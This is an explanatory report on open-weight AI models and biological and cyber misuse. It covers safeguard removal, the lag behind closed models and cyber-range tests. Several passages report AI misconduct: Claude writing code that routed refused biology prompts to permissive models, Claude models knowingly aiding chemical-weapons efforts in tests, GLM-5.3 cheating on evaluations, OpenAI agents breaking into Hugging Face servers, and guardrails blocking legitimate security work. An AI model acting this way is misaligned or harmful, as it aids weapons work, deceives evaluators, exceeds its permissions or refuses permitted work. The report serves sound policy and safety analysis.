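# Can open-weight AI models be made safe enough against catastrophic biological and cyber misuse?

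## What an open-weight release is and which safeguards it gives up

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and change it. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a prompt. Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the DeepSeek and Kimi models from China are open-weight. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises. Users send text to those servers through a website or a programming interface (API) and get text back.

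The dispute over open weights concerns the most capable models and mainly two kinds of misuse: biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model that can help a virologist or a security engineer may also help someone who wants to start an epidemic or break into a hospital network. Companies that run closed models work hard to tell these users apart, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do so once the model has been downloaded. This mattered less when open-weight models were far behind the leading closed ones, but by November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put them less than a year behind, with the gap shrinking.

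People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidelines that the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI. Their licences may also depart from the ten criteria that open-source software has to meet. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives Meta's Llama 2 as an example. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains that open weights let people run a model, while open source lets them build a similar one. The missing parts hardly matter for misuse, since nobody needs the training data to run or alter a model. They matter more to an outside researcher who wants to find out where a model learned something.

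The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, at a small fraction of the original cost. A developer might fine-tune a general model to work better in a language that the big companies neglect. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning as a service and can inspect the data customers send them, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes, but nobody inspects the data that people use to fine-tune a downloaded model.

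Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity to restore behaviour or knowledge its developer tried to block. Malicious fine-tuning is one form. A user who jailbreaks a model instead finds a wording that gets past the safeguards without removing them. Jailbreaks work on both closed and open models, whereas most tampering requires access to the weights.

### One request through a closed service

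Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company does not claim that any of them meant harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. On 1 October, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that Anthropic could disclose these cases partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees.

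One case involves nearly every safeguard a closed provider has. It came to light in May 2026 through a request for help writing a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research genetically alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, and the applicants were interested in mutations that would help the virus spread and evade the immune system.

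Anthropic does not offer Claude in the region where these researchers worked, but an identity check failed to keep them out. A platform that served dozens of life scientists routed their traffic through machines in the United States, and its developers used grey-market resellers and accounts under invented identities.

Anthropic's request filter did better. It is a classifier, a separate program that screens traffic for dangerous biology, and Anthropic says it blocked every exchange about the grant. The model itself can also refuse a request that passes the filter, which developers train it to do. The platform's developers evidently found refusals inconvenient, because they built a fallback that used a competitor's model for anything Claude would refuse.

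The blocked request then led to a human investigation. Anthropic's staff noticed that the application read like civilian research but placed the work at a military institute. They traced the request and found the platform, its customers and its routes. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. It also used what it had learned to update its safeguards. Such an update reaches every user at once because they all depend on the same servers.

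The operator was back within days of the ban, and within weeks was developing the platform from consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners whose service retained no data. The platform's developer changed the routing to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a prompt Claude would normally refuse was still sent to Claude. Claude wrote much of that code, which the developer had described as a fix for excessive refusals. Meanwhile, the chikungunya research advanced, with Claude giving editorial help.

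The other cases are just as mixed. A researcher planning experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this person to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest, and the company judges that the help was mostly clerical. Opus 5, a much more capable model, drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The application focused on weakening the virus, and the filter did not block it. Two toxin projects also went ahead largely unhindered, as intended, because the filter is designed to keep novices from obtaining known weapons and these were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic concludes that a filter alone cannot separate good from bad uses here, and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only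 to users it has reason to trust.

A model's own refusals can also fail. Axios reported in *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) that, in tests, Anthropic had found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly supporting, in small ways, efforts toward chemical weapons.

The September disclosure warrants some caution because it rests on conversations that outsiders cannot read. Anthropic also sells closed access, and it did not sign a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. But much of what it disclosed is unflattering to the company, so the failures are easier to believe than the successes.

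### The same request to a downloaded copy

Suppose the grant writer had instead downloaded a model of similar ability.

| Safeguard | Closed service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The provider can turn away regions and customers | There is no account to check |
| Request filter | Runs on the provider's servers | The user can leave it out |
| The model's own refusal | Sits in weights the user cannot touch | Sits in weights the user can change |
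| Monitoring | The provider can study traffic across accounts | The developer sees nothing |
| Account ban | Cuts off access until the user finds another way in | There is nothing to cut off |
| Later repair | Reaches every user at once | Reaches only those who choose to install it |

A developer can publish a filter along with the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says this is worth doing for honest users, but other users can easily switch the filter off. The remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the weights before release. The usual one is refusal training, but it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, where tampering can expose it.

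The developer would also know almost nothing about how people use the model. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. OpenAI can see that figure, but it can't tell from it what people do with their copies. By comparison, Anthropic could search 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and count roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

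In one of the weapons cases in the same disclosure, an actor in China who was building software to plan the suppression of air defences ran a self-hosted model on an internal network alongside Claude. Anthropic banned the Claude accounts, but the self-hosted model is presumably still running.

The contrast is a little less sharp in practice than in the table. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can keep logs and apply filters much as a closed provider does, although a user who dislikes the filters can take the weights elsewhere. The largest models also need expertise and expensive hardware to run and fine-tune. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But they add that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. Such copies are already common.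 CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual label for a model altered so that it stops refusing.

### Irreversible, unmonitored, modifiable

Three properties of a release account for these losses. It is irreversible, its use is unmonitored, and the model is modifiable.

A developer cannot undo an open-weight release. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public. A developer and the sites that host its model can stop offering the file, but existing copies still work, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out that users can pass them on whatever the developer wants. Waiting therefore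 has some value, because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Z.AI, for example, let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights.

Developers cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies of a model, so they miss dangerous requests as they happen. After an attack, they also cannot give investigators the conversations that preceded it or identify the account behind them. Anthropic adjusted its safeguards after watching people get around them, but the developer of a downloaded model has to guess what people will try.

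A user can modify an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, or train it further on, say, virology papers to make it better at dangerous work. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* rates this further training as harder than removing an external filter, because it requires suitable data, computing power and technical skill. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data also sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident. Closed models carry the same risks when the provider sells fine-tuning, but the provider can inspect the data and withdraw the service.

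How much these properties matter depends on what the model can do for an attacker. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools available. If a search engine and a textbook would work as well, the uplift is close to zero, even if the model's answer looks alarming. Anthropic uses the word more loosely to mean how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, and judges that by speed, scale and depth.

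Developers try to anticipate uplift with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it switched on stricter protections as a precaution, including measures on the deployed service to stop the model from assisting with certain weapons-related tasks. A company that publishes weights can't switch on such measures afterwards, so it has to determine before release whether the model crosses a threshold. It also has to test the modified versions an attacker could make from the published model.

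OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company fine-tuned the model as an adversary might, kept the resulting versions private, and tested them in biology and chemistry and in cyber operations. None reached the relevant threshold, "High". Tse and colleagues go further and argue that an open-weight model should count as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one, because more people can alter it and nobody controls where it runs.

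The features that remove the safeguards are also the reason people want open weights. Researchers can study a model's internals, which some safety research requires and an API does not expose. The release of DeepSeek R1 let independent groups do such research on a model near the frontier. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own premises without sending data to the developer. Open-weight models also tend to cost less, and they protect users from suddenly losing a supplier. In April 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported, Anthropic cut off a company's 60-odd accounts, apparently through an automated mistake. Two months later, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*, Anthropic switched off two of its models after a directive from the US government. Hugging Face had a milder version of this problem in July 2026, when its staff were investigating a break-in to its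 servers by OpenAI's agents. The guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the staff's reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models to help with the investigation.

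## The argument that frontier open-weight releases cannot be made safe enough

The objection to open weights is mostly about releasing frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. It has five premises.

1. Releasing a model's weights removes the developer's controls for good.
2. Open-weight models follow closed ones within months to abilities that could cause mass harm.
3. No safeguard built into the weights yet withstands a determined user.
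4. Defences outside the model, such as patched software and vaccines, will not be ready in time.
5. The resulting harm is more than society should accept.

The conclusion is that frontier releases will become too dangerous unless a technical breakthrough overturns the third premise.

The first four premises are empirical, although the second and fourth are partly forecasts. The fifth is a value judgement about how much harm to accept, and measurements of expected harm can't settle it.

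### What depends on each premise

Hardly anyone disputes that release removes the developer's controls, but people disagree about how much those controls are worth. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, points out in *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that closed models can be tampered with too. But a closed provider that finds a vulnerability can still fix it, while the developer of an open model can't patch or recall every downloaded copy. If it could, an open release would carry much the same risk as a closed service with imperfect filters, and there would be no separate case against it.

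The second premise combines a short lag between closed and open models with dangerous abilities. In July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the lag at perhaps three to five months. The same month, *Import AI 465*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), relayed the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) estimate of four to seven months for cyber skills. A longer lag would not refute the premise, since a dangerous model that arrives two years late is still dangerous. It would mainly give defenders more time.

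The premise fails if open-weight models never reach such abilities, or if the abilities help attackers less than people fear. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, writes in CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* that we should assume all frontier models will eventually be able to give terrorists meaningful help unless guardrails prevent it. Without that assumption, the argument is only a warning about a danger that could arrive at some unknown time.

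The conclusion singles out safeguards because AI developers could make the premise about them false through their own work. If a safeguard did hold, the conclusion would no longer apply to the models that had it. It would still apply to models released without it, including copies people had already downloaded. The safeguard would also have to keep holding, because nobody can repair downloaded copies if someone breaks it a year later.

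Another objection to this argument is that defences outside the model could reduce the risk. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticises a "fixation on model safeguards as silver bullets" when security firms can fix vulnerabilities and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. If those defences were ready, it would matter much less that a user could strip a model's safeguards. Guerra's team also wants obstacles at every stage of a biological attack, from limits on access to the model and synthetic DNA to early detection and a quick response.

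Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, expects closed models to provide the defence against misuse of open ones. He thinks that by 2028 closed models could be so far ahead that whoever controls them would probably catch a terrorist group using an open model to build a weapon, though he says he isn't confident. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, the February 2026 essay that includes his remarks, counters that such protection would require worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, which no country could set up alone. Evidence that AI can help with bioweapons has also arrived well before any AI that could stop them.

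The premise about outside defences may hold for only one of the two dangers, because a software company can fix a flaw much faster than a government can vaccinate a population. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running AI newsletter, expects open models to match Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding software flaws, within about a year. In *AI #179 Part 2* he predicts that defenders will fix some of the flaws in time and that everyone will live with the consequences of the rest.

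Without the fifth premise, the other four describe a danger but leave open whether to accept it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt separates these questions in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*. He thinks it likely that several companies have, or soon will have, models that can significantly help amateurs make bioweapons, but he treats whether it would be bad for such models to have open weights as a further question. Others make a prediction instead of a value judgement. Anton Leicht, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says there is a level of risk that nation states won't tolerate in open models. He may be right, but that doesn't settle what governments ought to tolerate.

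The blogger Scott Alexander accepts much of the danger but would still wait. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that AI will make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective. He therefore expects small attacks to come first and to panic governments into banning open weights. The weak point, which he concedes, is that bioterrorism is very rare and AI is improving fast, so there may be no small attack before a catastrophic one.

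The "unless" clause in the conclusion is therefore too narrow. A breakthrough in safeguards would defeat the argument, but so would adequate outside defences or a public that knowingly accepted the risk.

### Impossible, insufficient or unproven

Some people who say that safeguards on open-weight models don't work mean that no safeguard could ever work. Others mean that none works yet, or only that nobody has shown that one does.

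Mowshowitz takes the strongest position. He titles one section of his newsletter "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This" and calls this a fact about the world. He allows that people may still think releasing such models is worth doing. Alexander agrees on the technical point but is neutral on open-weights policy.

Neither of them offers a proof. They argue that a user who can change every weight in a model can undo whatever its developer did. That is true of a user with unlimited time, data and money, but such a user could also train a dangerous model from scratch, so no safeguard could meet a standard that required stopping them. In practice it matters how much time, data and money the tampering takes, and how many people have enough of all three. Mowshowitz is right that people easily remove the safeguards from today's models, but this is weak evidence about methods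 that nobody has invented yet.

The claim that present methods are insufficient has much better support, and several institutions make it outright. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes with only dozens of training examples. AISI also calls better techniques a major frontier for future progress, so it evidently doesn't regard the problem as hopeless. Guerra's team found that removing safeguards was trivial and cheap, and she says it is unclear whether anyone will ever build tamper-resistant ones. *Beyond the binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), makes the broadest claim, that neither existing regulations nor existing safeguards can contain these models' systemic risks.

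Some opponents of restricting open-weight models agree that safeguards can be removed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that limiting access to models may undermine safety, but accepts that users can fine-tune guardrails away with minimal computing resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes safeguards as relatively easy to remove, with a partial exception for data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data before training. It rates data filtering as the hardest safeguard to remove.

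People who agree about safeguards still disagree about the conclusion. The February essay makes nearly all of the argument, saying that guardrails can be removed, nobody can monitor private use, bad actors have access by default, and the world has no adequate defence. Yet it opposes regulating open models today and favours spending the remaining time looking for alternatives. Mowshowitz comes closer to endorsing the conclusion, but he does not allow for the breakthrough. When Alexander asked in August 2026 who was leading the side against open weights, his answer was "Nobody's admitted to it."

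The most cautious claim is that safeguards have not been proven sufficient, so developers must test them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of CFG acknowledge in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that researchers have criticised tamper-resistant methods for damaging useful abilities or being easy to get around. But they think it is "far too early to dismiss their efficacy". They want shared standards for release because developers currently judge their own models. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to test it further. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

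MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, proposes testing open models as strictly as closed ones and banning those that fail. A common objection is that the tests would be pointless because an attacker will use a modified version of the model. MacCarthy replies that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave the safeguards out.

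A better reply would be that regulators should test the modified version. OpenAI had already tested a modified version of gpt-oss. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, that version did worse than o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold for biological risk.

If a safeguard is easy to remove, however, testing the altered model measures little more than its raw ability, and every sufficiently capable model will fail. Someone who asks only for testing could therefore end up blocking the same releases as someone who is already convinced that safeguards are insufficient. The two positions would differ if a developer invented a better safeguard, because the developer could use the test to prove that it works.

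### Amodei's statement and the charge of self-interest

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the "unproven" position in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. At the time, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic was also being criticized for not joining the July industry letter.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a "public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and whether anyone publishes the weights is irrelevant to that. His second fear includes cyber and biological attacks, and he accepts that open-weight models may be riskier here because their developers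 lose control of them. But he argued that the proposed ban would do nothing about this risk, because the bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment risk is the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). He says the tests would have to be global and include China to be effective. He also supports chip export controls and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's.

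Amodei is less pessimistic than Mowshowitz about whether safeguards can work. He thinks testing should determine whether open models pose an increased risk and whether developers can reduce it. He also cites modular training, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched, as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

Amodei is more pessimistic about outside defences. The industry letter claimed that open models strengthen defenders, but he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, he worries that a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials. He says defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. He wants pre-release testing to settle such questions, but testing how much a model helps an attacker would still leave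 open how quickly a country could vaccinate its people.

Alexander found the statement ambiguous. It praises models without dangerous capabilities, but he says the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei proposes testing them but, unlike MacCarthy, doesn't spell out what should happen to a model that fails.

Capable free models threaten Anthropic's business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that critics, including White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused the company of invoking safety to protect its sales. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) described the same criticism. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

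That is a good answer about the ban, which Amodei opposes, but a weaker one about the measures he supports. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow the Chinese companies that make many of the strongest open-weight models. Mandatory tests could also be easier for Anthropic to pass, because only a closed provider can count filters and account checks among its safeguards. Such a rule would favour Anthropic whatever Amodei's motives, though it might still be justified if the difference in risk is real.

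Mowshowitz turns the accusation against the companies that signed the letter. He argues that firms such as Nvidia and Microsoft want cheap models because these make their own products more valuable, and that they show no wish to open those products. Google and OpenAI don't fit either accusation neatly, since they sell closed models and signed after first abstaining. Mowshowitz thinks they gave up nothing by signing.

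The motives on both sides are hard to establish, but some of Amodei's claims can be checked regardless of his motives. AISI and RAND, neither of which sells AI models, also report that users can easily remove the safeguards on open weights. His expectation that biology will favour attackers is less well supported, since the statement offers only the vaccine example.

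## Cyber attacks: how close open-weight models are to the strongest closed ones

The second premise is that open-weight models match closed ones within months in abilities that could cause mass harm. This is easiest to check for cyberattacks, because testers can measure how far a model gets in attacking a simulated company network, and they have done this with several open-weight models. There is also a growing record of attackers using such models against real networks.

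### How to measure a lag

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. A programmer who publishes as yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, reduces this to a subtraction. Suppose an open-weight model comes out on date D and scores S on some test, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S. Then:

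lag = D − T

The open-weight model GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on a general index of model ability. The closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. No open-weight model had yet reached 60, so researchers could not measure the lag at that level, and the 3.4-month figure leaves out any recent jump by closed models.

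The measured gap also depends on the test. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January. That gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a narrower test, which asks models about photos of partly built IKEA furniture.

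An average over many subjects can hide a weak one. A developer with limited computing power may, for example, concentrate on coding and neglect images. Open-weight models can also lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones, since a small early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Both effects matter for cyberattacks, which require particular skills and often take many steps.

### What the cyber tests found

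The estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in cyber skills comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI's first public comparison of open and closed models. It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two models AISI considered most likely to lead the open-weight field.

The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, while the hardest 8 normally require more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

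For the second test AISI used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with vulnerabilities that a model has to find and exploit in sequence. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small company and has 32 steps and about 20 machines. AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

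V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a frontier model for cyber even when it came out. Calculated as above, V4-Pro's lag on this range is more than seven months. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months for the two models therefore slightly understates V4-Pro's lag.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. The difference matters for misuse because a moderately skilled person could redirect a model that had lost track of its plan. The ranges also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier to attack than a well-run network. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models,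 and it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Safeguards hardly affected the testing. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but its refusals never delayed the testers for long. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro against about 70 targets for the price of one Opus run, which may be more useful to them than a more capable model.

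AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of models from 2025, so by its estimates the gap had narrowed. But a lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber when it came out, but rated it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

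The Chinese company Moonshot AI overtook it in July with Kimi K3. AISI and CAISI jointly tested that model on ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The benchmark measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, according to CAISI. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 also helped with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing.

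Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed within weeks. The company published the model's cyber scores, but vetting by security partners delayed the release of the weights by two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October, Alexander Barry of Epoch ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on a cyber-only version of Epoch's index, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

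| Measured by | Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Average of the best since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
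| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the last row is not evidence that the gap is widening again. Still, all the cyber figures are at least as long as Epoch's general figure of four months, so people who apply that figure to hacking probably expect dangerous open-weight models a little too soon. None of these results carries over to biology, as AISI notes about its own.

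### A dated forecast and how it has fared

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one of them should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

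This is an extrapolation. It assumes that the lag AISI measured at the level of February's closed models still applied after the jump in April, which was one of the largest AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

Anthropic researchers tested GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that, like Mythos Preview, it is strong at building complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has some interest in finding GLM-5.3 both capable and poorly safeguarded. CAISI's own assessment in September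 also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber.

Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag on Epoch's index suggests a slower pace. Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 by mid-August, so that lag would put it level with the strongest closed models of early 2026, well before Mythos Preview. By this measure, GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular had mixed results with the model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes some successful multistage attacks, but also separate evaluations in which the model broke its instructions. Such cheating makes benchmark scores harder to trust, but it is also a worrying trait in a model that can be used for hacking.

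The forecast has therefore partly come true, because an open-weight model that writes serious exploits arrived within the window. But neither Anthropic's comparison nor Epoch's index shows a completed run of The Last Ones, and their results conflict on whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview.

The second date is 1 September 2026, when OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the cyber level above the "High" threshold that gpt-oss had stayed below. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. Barry's lag would put it in March or April.

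Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has made much the same forecast. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes him as expecting open models with cyber abilities like Astra's during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. As of December 2026, that period had not yet begun. GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch's index in October, was still at a level that closed models had passed long before Astra.

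Another problem is that the forecast starts from "Critical", which is OpenAI's judgement of its own model and not a score, so it can't be used in the subtraction. To check the forecast properly, someone will have to run the same test on Astra and its open-weight competitors.

On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had failed every time. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has much better defences than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a route through them. The models had to gain control of the research systems without guidance. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6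 Astra.

AISI described these findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is fair in that a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results, but several conditions also made the models' task easier. A misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended, one of Windows' standard protections was off, and no security team was watching. Haigh warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks unaided.

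AISI also tested both models with their safeguards disabled, which OpenAI's customers can't do. That is an important caveat for a closed model, but someone who downloads an open-weight model of equal ability can disable its safeguards, so for them the test is close to normal use.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anyone who runs a model that can find software flaws can use it for attack or defence. Whether wide access favours attackers or defenders depends largely on how fast each can act on the flaws they find. An attacker needs one working exploit and one vulnerable machine, while a defender has to write a fix, make sure it doesn't break anything and get it installed everywhere.

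Defenders do have one advantage, which is that they can go first. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues say that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Such a head start lasts roughly as long as the lag between closed and open-weight models. If the lag is six months, defenders have about six months to fix the flaws they found with the closed model before anyone can find them with an open-weight one.

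A security patch can help attackers, because anyone can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw it fixed. Turning the flaw into an exploit used to require scarce expertise, but Anthropic says this obstacle has largely disappeared. It gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model produced 8 working exploits. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, it built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The first demonstration of a Windows flaw took 31 minutes and the slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

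Open-weight models can now do some of this too. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of some fixes before it sends the update to users. Researchers at Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits would need only one click from the victim, and even users who install every update on the day it appears would have been exposed. The result partly reflects Mozilla's release process, and Mozilla could reduce the danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

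Attackers already exploit some flaws within a day of disclosure. Digital Today reports two cases from 2026, both in open-source programming tools. Attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow 20 hours after its disclosure and one in Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes. The NCSC now tells organisations to patch within hours rather than days.

Many defenders won't patch in time. Security teams often have to test a patch first in case it crashes something, and many fixes require taking a system offline. According to Axios, most attacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't yet patched. Those attacks don't require a model that can find new flaws, so an open-weight model half a year behind the frontier may be good enough.

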